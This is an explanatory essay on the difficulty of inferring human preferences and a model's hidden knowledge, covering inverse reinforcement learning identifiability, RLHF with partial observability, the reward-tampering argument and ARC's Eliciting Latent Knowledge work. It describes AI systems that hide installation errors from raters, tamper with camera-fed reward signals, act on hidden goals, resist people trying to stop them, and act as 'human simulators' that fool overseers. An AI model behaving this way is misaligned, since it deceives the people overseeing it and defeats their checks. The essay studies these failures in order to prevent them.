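Ann and Ben pursue their goals competently. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers people who may not. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning and biases. Observers see only the policy p(R), which is what the person does in each situation.

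Every policy fits several very different pairs:

- a planner that maximises reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises reward, with the negative of that reward function
- a planner that follows the policy out of habit, with a reward of zero for everything

Any reward function fits any policy when paired with a planner that ignores rewards. A model that forecasts a person perfectly can therefore attribute any reward function to them without scoring worse. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem to an assistant acting on the person's behalf. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst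 possible loss.

The same difficulty arises when someone influences the person. If a shopper buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, the purchase has two possible explanations. The shopper may have wanted the product and chosen rationally, or the advert may have overridden their judgement. A system that learns from purchases and also chooses the adverts can itself produce purchases that seem to support the first explanation.

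### Does simplicity favour the true split?

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program for a planner and a reward function becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the list need only a few instructions beyond the policy, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing the sign of a person's reward function and making the planner undo the reversal also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the person's real goals to their exact opposites.

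Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that a realistic pair is considerably more complex than the three in the list, because it has to specify where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

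This part of the argument is weaker. A realistic pair of planner and reward function can be complex and still be the shortest way to specify the policy. If the brain works by applying a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program for the person's habits may contain both. A similar argument would also seem to count against the laws of nature, since one could replace them with a list of everything that happens, yet preferring simple laws has worked well for physicists.

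Physicists, however, mostly need predictions, and here the observer already has perfect ones. The observer still has to label one part of the person's psychology as a goal and another as a mistake. Even the shortest program might not include such labels, and the brain might not divide neatly into goals and mistakes.

Banning the three pairs in the list isn't enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could mix them, for instance by treating the person as acting from habit in some situations and as a maximiser in others. Asking people what they want gives useful evidence, but their answers are also behaviour. To interpret a statement like "I'd exercise if I had more discipline", we need to assume something about when people are honest and know themselves.

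Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observations can't supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's motives. A model can learn the shared assumptions by predicting human judgements, such as "she only bought it because of the advert". Training then rewards the model for agreeing with the people who make those judgements, even if they are wrong.

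It may also help to look at how someone reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks she will win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and thinks from his manner that he has the better hand. Both her goals and her beliefs are opposite in the two cases, so she makes the same choice. If we could read her decision procedure, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half. That would suggest she wants the money, provided we have correctly understood what each part of the procedure represents.

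### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming a particular planner. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what unlimited data can reveal about the reward function under that assumption in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They describe the remaining ambiguity as the set of changes to the reward function that would leave the data the same.

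A small example has three states: home, café and office. Every morning Dana can walk directly to the office, which is worth 0.8 to her, or go through the café. She discounts the second step of a journey to 0.9 of its value. Going to the café is worth 1 to her because she likes the coffee, and the walk from there to the office is worth nothing. An observer might instead think the coffee is worth nothing to her and the walk from the café to the office is worth 1.11 because she enjoys the park on the way. The café route would still be worth 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1.

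Going from one explanation to the other is a case of potential shaping. We choose a number Φ(s) for each state and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. If Φ is −1.11 for the café and 0 elsewhere, the step into the café loses 1 and the step out of it gains 1.11. After discounting, the changes cancel.

The table lists what an observer could learn about Dana from different kinds of data. A noisy chooser picks the better option more often when the difference in value is larger, following a formula the observer knows.

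| Data | Changes the data can't detect, besides rewards for impossible or unreachable steps | What observers learn about Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choices | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal | The café route is better |
| Noisy choices | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible results of an action while keeping its average | The café route is better by 0.2 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike | The café route is better by 0.2 |
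| Noisy comparisons of parts of journeys | None | Coffee is worth 1 and the park nothing |
| Perfect comparisons of parts of journeys | Rescaling, and sometimes other changes that preserve the order | She prefers coffee to the park |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones because the error rate depends on how much better one option is. Under the usual formula, someone might choose the better of two options 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. Someone who never makes mistakes would choose it every time in both cases. This only works if each comparison is repeated many times and the exact form of the noise is known. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to fit such a formula perfectly.

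### When the ambiguity is harmless

The ambiguity doesn't matter if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand. A navigation app that only has to recommend Dana's best route can send her through the café without establishing whether she goes for the coffee or the park. Skalse and colleagues show that, in a fixed environment, most kinds of data provide enough information to find an optimal policy.

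When actions have uncertain results, even perfect comparisons between outcomes may not be enough to determine which action someone would prefer. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. If the values are 10, 4 and 0, an even chance of A or C is worth 5 on average, which is better than a guaranteed B. If they are 10, 6 and 0, the guaranteed B is better. The comparisons are the same in both cases because the order of the outcomes doesn't change.

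New conditions can make a harmless ambiguity harmful. Suppose the park closes and a bus, which Dana neither likes nor dislikes, replaces the walk from the café. She should still take the café route if she goes for the coffee, but should now walk directly to the office if she goes for the park. Nobody had seen her take the bus before, so the earlier data did not constrain how much she might like or dislike it.

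Changing how often familiar results occur can have the same effect. Suppose the café is quiet on half of all mornings and full of Dana's friends on the other half. The average value of going is 1 whether she values quiet at 2 and friends at 0, or the reverse. If her friends start coming on nine mornings in ten, the average falls to 0.2 if she goes for the quiet and rises to 1.8 if she goes for her friends.

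Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. For any action whose results have become more or less likely, and any average value we choose, some reward function fits all the original choices and gives the action that value in the new environment. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on which result follows the action. If the reward could depend only on the current state and the action, this particular ambiguity would disappear.

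### Learning from several environments

The changes that cause trouble after training can resolve the ambiguity if observers see how people respond to them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first comes from rescaling a reward function, which is harmless because it doesn't change behaviour in any environment. The second arises when reward functions lead to the same choices in one environment but different choices in others. An experimenter who can freely design environments needs only a few to eliminate the second kind. For example, they could pay Dana to walk directly to the office and see whether she switches. Each well-chosen payment halves the range of possible values for the café route, so ten payments narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

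Comparing people with different levels of patience can also provide the missing information. Suppose Eve wants what Dana wants but counts the next step at only half its value. The café route is still worth 1 to her if the attraction is coffee, but only 0.56 if it is the park, in which case she should go directly to the office. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao et al., 2021) proves a general result for a common model of noisy choice. If two agents share a reward function but their environments or discount rates differ enough, their behaviour determines that function up to an added constant. If they don't share one, the analysis may reveal that no reward function fits both.

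*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for recovering a reward function that several agents share. Each agent's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, so two agents in a three-state environment leave six unknowns. Because the agents share a reward function, these unknowns must satisfy a set of linear equations. Observers can recover the reward up to an added constant if the equations leave only that constant undetermined, which requires five independent equations in this example.

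These results assume that observers know how patient each person is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops this assumption. In its toy environment with two experts, every pair of assumed discount factors led to a reward function that explained both experts' behaviour, so observers could not tell from the fit whether the assumed factors were wrong. About 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

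Many people also discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to them. It proves that reward functions that such a person's behaviour can't distinguish can make different actions optimal for someone who discounts at a constant rate. Suppose Fay halves the value of rewards that come one step later, and walking directly to the office is worth 1.2 to her. She goes directly whether the coffee is worth 1 or the park is worth 2. An assistant that plans for her with a constant discount factor of 0.9 should also go directly if she likes the coffee, but if she likes the park it should go through the café, because that route is now worth 1.8. Whether the assistant should correct her impatience or respect it is another normative question.

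### Learning from people who see only part of what happened

Developers often train models on people's ratings instead of inferring goals from everyday behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a model's behaviour, and the trainers use these comparisons to learn a reward function. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the raters don't see everything the model did. They assume that raters form a belief about what happened in each example and compare the examples' expected values under that belief.

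One of their examples involves an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. In this simplified version, the installation works half the time. Success is worth 2, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2 because it is harder to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The best policy is to leave errors visible, which averages 0.5, while hiding them averages 0.

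After a hidden failure, the rater sees an empty log. If the rater gives a hidden error a probability of q and otherwise assumes that the assistant skipped the installation, the empty log looks worth −2q. To the rater, the policy of hiding errors has an average value of

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2q) = 1 − q.

This is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.5. With q = 0.1, hiding errors looks worth 0.9, so training favours it over the honest policy. Lang and colleagues calculated the corresponding threshold for their own version of the example, and the assistants they trained switched exactly at that threshold.

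In another example, a successful installation normally leaves the log empty. If raters suspect that an empty log means the assistant skipped the work, the assistant learns to produce a long log to prove it did the work, even though the raters would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the behaviour in the first example deceptive inflation.

They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these problems when compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, because its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower than those of the truly optimal policy. So either the overestimate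 is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate is smaller, which is overjustification, or both.

Trainers can do better if they know what the raters believe after each observation and look for a reward function that explains the ratings given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary RLHF in four small tests. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while their method found it in three tests, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, if correct beliefs would have left no ambiguity about those values.

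Ambiguity often remains. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors. The ratings therefore determine only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function that assigns a much higher reward to success with error-hiding fits the ratings as well as the true one, and training on it would again teach the assistant to hide errors.

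The raters' beliefs are also hidden from the trainers, so the problem of Ann and Ben arises again. A rater who values an empty log at −0.2 may think there is a 10% chance of a hidden error worth −2, or a 20% chance of one worth −1.

### Predicting what a trained system will do

The same methods apply to an AI system whose beliefs and goals are unknown. Richens and Everitt recovered an agent's causal model by querying it under many interventions, but safety testers may only see how a system behaves in training. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what can be inferred from this behaviour about the system's choices in new conditions. They assume that the system acts as if it has a causal model of the world and maximises expected utility, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training conditions.

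In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. In training, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. All of them recover with A, and half recover with B. The AI must then choose between A and B for people taking a second drug that gives everyone high blood pressure.

The training data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond if a drug raised their blood pressure. The AI could believe that A would cure anywhere from none to all of them, so its estimate of the recovery rate with A lies between 40% and 100%. For B, it lies between 20% and 80%. The difference between A and B could be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points, so observers can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match on everything in training. One predicts recovery rates of 80% with A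 and 20% with B, and the other predicts 40% with A and 80% with B.

Observers can rule out a choice if the new conditions were common enough in training. Suppose 90% of patients already had high blood pressure, and among them everyone given A recovered, as did half of those given B. An AI that knows this must expect at least 90% of all patients to recover with A and at most 55% with B, so it will choose A whatever it believes about the other 10%.

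Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions in the original example. The table gives the possible differences between the expected results of A and B, as estimated by the AI. A positive difference means the AI prefers A.

| What observers know or assume | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the training data exactly | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
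| It pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the official one is | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| 90% of new patients have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | 1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | 1 |

The third row covers a hidden goal. If observers know how closely the AI's goal matched the official one in training, they can still narrow down what it might do elsewhere. Without that knowledge, the range widens to −1 to 1, and they can't predict anything. In the last row, the AI's behaviour in training doesn't help observers at all, however much of it they have seen.

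The AI's beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Suppose an AI is fair by its own standards if it believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour in training is compatible with this belief and also with the belief that group membership matters a great deal. Testers therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system intends to be fair in this sense. They can infer somewhat more about its beliefs on whether its decisions harm people, using bounds like those Tian and Pearl derived.

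### Hypotheses about where reward comes from

A system that seeks reward may have rival hypotheses about what produces it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne described an example in 2022, an imaginary box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The AI can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera reads. The two have always been the same, so the AI can't tell from past rewards which hypothesis is right.

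Unlike a forecaster watching undisturbed pumps, the AI can test which hypothesis is right by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box usually shows 0.8 and the effort of testing reduces reward by 0.5. If the camera hypothesis is right, the card brings an extra 0.2 per step, or 200 over a thousand steps. An AI that gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.1 expects to gain 20, and the test is worthwhile at any probability above 0.0025. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would go on to secure its control over the reward signal, with potentially catastrophic results if people tried to stop it.

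Trainers could try to prevent this by including cases where someone covers the camera and entering a reward of zero for them. The AI might then conclude that its reward is whatever number the trainers enter. Every reward fits that hypothesis, because the trainers enter every reward. An AI that instead believes its reward depends on the state of the world can at best predict rewards equally well, and it predicts them less accurately whenever the trainers make a mistake. In the software example, the ratings favour the belief that raters reward clean-looking logs over the belief that they reward working software.

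The argument depends on the AI planning to obtain reward. An AI driven by a collection of habits, one of the alternatives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, might never consider what produces its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also assume that the AI has no strong inductive bias towards the intended hypothesis, and that it gives up little by testing the alternative. An AI that cares only about the next two steps would expect to gain just 0.04 from the card, so it wouldn't bother. Many deployed models no longer receive reward, so a hypothesis about its source affects their behaviour only if training has left them with a goal that depends on it.

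## Can a model be trained to report hidden facts that its trainers cannot check?

Trainers who try to reward a model for correct answers can only reward answers they believe are correct. On questions they can check, these are usually the same answers, so the model might learn either to state the truth or to state what its trainers would conclude. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how trainers could get a model to report what it knows even when they can't check it.

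### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with a camera and many machines run by an AI system. The system's predictor takes the latest video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos people would approve of.

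Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might stop a thief, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera an old picture. If the predicted videos look the same, the search won't favor the plan that protects the diamond. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the system could find ways to fool those sensors.

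The predictor may still contain the missing information. If it correctly predicts an unchanged picture because a plan freezes the camera, its calculations must somehow reflect the frozen camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They set aside questions without a clear answer, such as whether replacing a diamond's atoms one by one over many years counts as stealing it.

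The obvious way to train the reporter is to use situations simple enough that people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net to make inferences. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities from the values of the variables that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The people's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "on the pedestal" and "in a robber's bag".

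Suppose a plan freezes the camera's picture and a robber then takes the diamond. The predictor uses the first part of the video and the planned actions to infer that the picture will freeze and that the diamond will end up in the robber's bag. Because the picture will be frozen, it predicts a video that still shows the diamond on its pedestal.

A direct translator reads the predictor's variables for points in space, finds that the diamond is in the bag, and converts this into the matching value in the people's net. It then answers that the diamond is gone.

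A human simulator takes only the two parts of the video and the actions from the predictor, then works out what a person would infer from them. For example, before seeing the second part, a person might give a 90% chance that the diamond stays safe, a 9.9% chance of a theft that the camera shows, and a 0.1% chance of a theft behind a faked picture. The second part shows the diamond, which rules out the visible theft. The probability of a fake is now 0.001/0.901, or about 0.1%, so the simulator answers that the diamond is still there.

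In training, the thieves are clumsy and carry the diamond out in full view, so both reporters answer that it is gone. If training produces the simulator, the system will again favour plans that fool people, because the reporter will approve them.

Now suppose that trainers label 1,000 cases and give one point for each answer that matches the label.

| Labels | Direct translator | Human simulator |
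|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 wrong in a predictable way | 980 | 1,000 |
| 20 wrong in an unpredictable way | 980 | 980 |

The case in the middle row might arise if people always mistake a certain glass replica for the diamond. The simulator learns to make the same mistake, while the translator loses a point each time it correctly reports the replica.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside because they expect that trainers can make them rare and that a strong enough inductive bias towards the translator would outweigh a few. For example, trainers might subtract a penalty for some internal feature that the simulator has and the translator lacks. A 50-point penalty would put the translator ahead by 980 to 950 despite the 20 errors, but a 10-point penalty would leave the simulator ahead by 990 to 980.

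### Would better labels help?

Labels from someone who knows more than an ordinary observer can separate the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider a trusted operator who tampers with the vault and then labels the case. If the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find, the operator might exploit one while an observer thinks only of three others. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong.

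But a better simulator could check all 100 flaws while still using only ideas people have. It would match every label the direct translator matches and would fail only when a plan exploits something no person understands, such as an unknown way to corrupt a memory chip.

Trainers could use AI assistants to extend human understanding, but this might cost too much. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of training the predictor, because developers might otherwise skip it. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, may find useful patterns with far less computation than assistants would need to discover and explain them. The simulator would then imitate people with the best assistance the budget allows, and any fact those people could not discover would stay hidden.

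When ARC announced a contest for solutions, it wrote that it suspected better data would not be enough. It thought the training score would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues formalize this problem by representing the environment as a causal influence diagram, which shows how variables affect one another, what the model observes when it answers, and what determines its reward. A second diagram represents the model's own beliefs about the environment. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's real value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the model's own diagram, given what the model observes.

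A football referee who relies on linesmen can make an honest but false call in two ways. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee always follows them, about one call in 100 is false. A referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes may also overrule a correct report. Better information would not have prevented that second error, because it comes from the referee's beliefs about how the reports arise.

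Friedl and colleagues prove that a model's honest answers are exactly its truthful ones if its observations completely settle the question and it performs well enough under every relevant change to its environment. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that such a model's causal beliefs are nearly correct. A model with perfectly correct beliefs would assign the true answer a probability of 1, so one with nearly correct beliefs assigns it more than one half, which makes it the model's best guess.

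The theorem doesn't apply to the referee with 99% accurate linesmen, or to any hidden cause that the evidence leaves in doubt. But rewarding true answers still favours honesty in those cases if someone can check every answer without error. If a model assigns probability q to an answer, its expected reward for giving that answer is also q, so it maximises its expected reward by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

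### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Evaluators make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if such mistakes occur in training, every model that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. They call such a model an evaluation simulator, a more general term for a human simulator.

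Suppose a model labels programs as correct or faulty, and an engineer checks the labels. Some programs contain a subtle bug that the model always recognises. If the engineer misses this bug 90% of the time, the model earns the most reward by calling those programs correct. If the engineer misses it 40% of the time, the honest label, "faulty", earns the most reward because the engineer usually agrees with it. Honesty can therefore still be the best policy for the model even when the engineer's mistake is common and the model can easily recognise where it occurs.

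The result applies to models that earn the maximum reward. The translator that scored 980 out of 1,000 falls 2% short, and real training often stops before closing a gap that small.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in another situation. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. In training, the same answers are best for both goals. A fully competent model that pursues the second goal therefore earns the maximum reward in training, but gives false answers wherever the evaluator would be wrong. If the training method may produce any model that earns the maximum reward, it may produce this one.

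### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

The conclusion is limited to "may" because the theorem shows that a dishonest model is possible but not how likely it is. The theorem also applies only to training that is indifferent between equally capable models, which Friedl and colleagues define as training that could produce any of them, as far as the developers know. This condition already contains most of the conclusion, and the proof adds that the evaluation simulator is one of the capable models.

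The paper's abstract leaves out the condition and states that no training strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. The theorem would not apply to developers who had good evidence that their method favours direct translation, because they would not be indifferent. It also does not rule out rewards based on a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine those workings, to provide feedback.

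The theorem assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem look easier than it is. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while its questioners believe in miasma, or bad air. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say that miasma was present, since the word refers to whatever really causes such outbreaks. If a poisoner made the guests ill, they think it should say that there was no miasma. The definition of honesty used by Friedl and colleagues can't settle such cases, because the AI's own diagram has no variable called miasma.

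They also point out that the problem differs from designing a good scoring rule. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest while the score still counts. A deployed model often receives no reward for its answers, so its honesty has to come from dispositions it acquired in training.

### What a single answer leaves out

Friedl and colleagues study models that give one answer, because people usually ask language models for statements rather than probabilities. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a model that is 51% sure the diamond is safe gives the same answer as one that is 99% sure. Suppose sending a guard costs 1 and an undetected theft costs 20. Without a guard, the expected loss is 9.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The owner should send a guard only in the first case, but can't tell which case it is from the answer "yes, it's safe".

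When there are more than two possibilities, an honest answer may be one the model thinks is probably false. Suppose the model gives a 40% chance that the diamond is on the pedestal, 35% that it is in a robber's bag and 25% that it is abroad. The model should answer "on the pedestal" if asked where the diamond is, but "no" if asked whether it is on the pedestal. Both answers are honest by the definition, and both earn the most reward on average.

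Friedl and colleagues remark that no scoring rule can elicit the most probable value, citing a 2014 result by Claudio Heinrich. That result concerns continuous quantities, such as how far the diamond has moved. For separate categories, a right-or-wrong reward elicits the most probable one, and *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) describes this reward as essentially the only score that does so. *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (Gneiting, 2017) shows that, under certain assumptions, the best answer is not always the most probable one if some mistakes are penalized more heavily than others.

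Trainers can learn more by varying the penalties for wrong answers. If the penalty is 19 points for a wrong "safe" and 1 point for a wrong "stolen", the model does best by answering "safe" only when it gives theft a probability below 5%. Other penalties would test other thresholds. If the penalty is t for a wrong "stolen" and 1 − t for a wrong "safe", where t is the threshold, the average penalty over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is half the Brier score. Asking for a probability and scoring it with the Brier score therefore tests every threshold at once.

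But training on stated probabilities still rewards the two reporters equally, since a simulator can state the probability that a person would give. Stated probabilities are also more sensitive to bad labels, since the Brier score, unless corrected, rewards a model for stating the probability of the label rather than the probability of the truth.

### Penalties for simplicity, speed and late information

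If two reporters give identical answers in training, a penalty can distinguish them only by their internal workings. Christiano and colleagues tried several penalties and looked for a counterexample to each, meaning a conceivable situation in which the penalty would still favour the simulator.

Penalising complexity seems promising, but it may favour a simulator over a translator. A simulator has to contain everything people know about the world and how they reason, while a translator needs only a dictionary, though the dictionary may be longer. Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. In the example, people see only how many cells are on in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or drift diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. As the patterns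 grow, this becomes longer than the people's own rules for how objects behave.

Limiting computation has a similar problem. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, but it may have to check an enormous number of cells to find one object, while a simulator may need little computation to reason as people do. Christiano and colleagues found this approach more promising, because someone might find training questions that are hard for a simulator and easy for a translator.

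Trainers could also penalise a reporter for using "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late. The predictor computes that a robber takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so a translator can answer early, while a simulator seems to need the finished video.

In the counterexample, a robber first freezes the camera's picture and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the picture is frozen, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it has computed that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This shortcut does not lower its score in training, because people are never fooled there.

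Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing answers across many cases. Suppose a plan fakes the picture 49% of the time and, independently, really stops the thief 1% of the time. A translator will report both events in about 0.5% of cases, the rate expected if they are independent. People who don't understand the plan think each event has a 1% chance, so when they see a safe diamond, they conclude that one or the other happened, with equal probability. A simulator will therefore report each event about a quarter of the time but almost never both, whereas independent events that frequent would coincide in about 6% of cases.

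Trainers could penalise this suspicious pattern. But a reporter could start from the simulator's answers and adjust them to remove any such patterns. It could do this with little computation, using a model only somewhat better than the people's instead of the predictor's full calculations. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample far from conclusive.

### Counterexamples from the prize contest

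The Alignment Research Center's contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, 32 of them won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as it handled every counterexample already published.

One winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a robber raises a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Raising it takes one second on the first attempt, and the time halves with each new attempt. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames. The direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone every time. The simulator's answer is the same for the first nine attempts but changes on the tenth, even though the tenth attempt is almost identical to the ninth.

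To apply this penalty, trainers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the natural measure is the change in the predictor's activations. But a predictor might store its beliefs as something like sentences, where adding "not" changes very little of the sentence but reverses its meaning. A translator's answers would then also jump after a small change in activations. Small physical differences can also have large effects, as when a tiny difference in a ball's speed decides which side of a ridge it ends up on.

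Other entrants proposed limiting how many of the predictor's activations the reporter may use. A translator might need only the few that represent the diamond, while a simulator needs to know what the video will show. The Alignment Research Center gave a different counterexample for each way of choosing the activations:

- **The reporter chooses them case by case.** The robber who freezes the picture is again a problem, because fewer activations may be enough to show what people will believe than to show what is true.
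- **Trainers fix them in advance.** A predictor that keeps a list of facts may store the diamond's location in a different place each time, so a translator wouldn't know where to look.
- **Trainers pick them at random, hoping that some selections allow only translation.** Suppose a translator needs 500 particular activations and a simulator needs 5 others. For even one selection in 1,000 to include all 500, trainers must keep each activation with a probability of about 0.986. Then 93% of the selections that allow translation also allow simulation.

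Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary between cases with identical videos, as a translator's answers would. A simulator can produce similar variation by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to choose among explanations a person would find plausible. Several proposals instead rewarded a reporter for being useful to a second model, which raises the separate question of whether its answers help to predict anything.

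Three winning entries would train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, and each later reporter would then need only a small update. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest. This becomes difficult when a predictor develops a new way of predicting, for example by tracking individual cells as well as whole objects. The translator then has to learn many new translations at once, and it may be simpler to add a simulator for that part. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

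Another proposal was to train on judgements from increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies this to language models by telling the model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it in deployment to answer for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had already objected that, under such methods, a model may learn to imitate a somewhat better evaluator who can still be fooled, or may behave badly when told that the evaluation is of a quality it never encountered in training.

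### Does a worst case tell us what training usually finds?

A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not that it usually does. ARC acknowledged that its cases "may or may not come up in practice", and Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that the simplest method would work, because predicting a situation already requires understanding it. Together, the counterexamples also make strong assumptions: an enormous predictor with a short description, a dictionary longer than a description of everything people know, and training questions that a simulator can answer with little computation. Researchers have begun to study language models to find out whether these assumptions hold for real networks.

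However, a real simulator may need less computation than the counterexamples assume, because a predictor trained on human behaviour already contains a model of what people believe, and the reporter could reuse it.

Christiano and colleagues had two main reasons to study the worst case. A method that works on today's models might fail once models understand much more than people do, perhaps with little warning. Researchers can also test an idea against imagined cases much faster than they can run an experiment. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

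Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a different training setup would rarely produce a dangerous model. Their predictor estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed dataset. Before training, a program rewrites most text as records of who claimed what, and reserves plain statements for things such as measurements, proofs and hypotheses. "The diamond is safe" and "a guard said the diamond is safe" therefore become different statements with different probabilities. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

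They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that this pattern is rare among untrained networks and that nothing in training selects for it.

The argument is weaker against a human simulator, because its mistakes all come from the rule of answering as a person would. A pattern of mistakes that would almost never arise by chance can be quite likely if a simple rule produces it. Separating claims from facts should make the predictor less likely to learn this rule, because the data no longer present people's opinions as the truth. But Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must achieve without providing one. The predictor also still has to learn from the surrounding evidence what a statement about a hidden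 fact means. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also cover an earlier version of this design.

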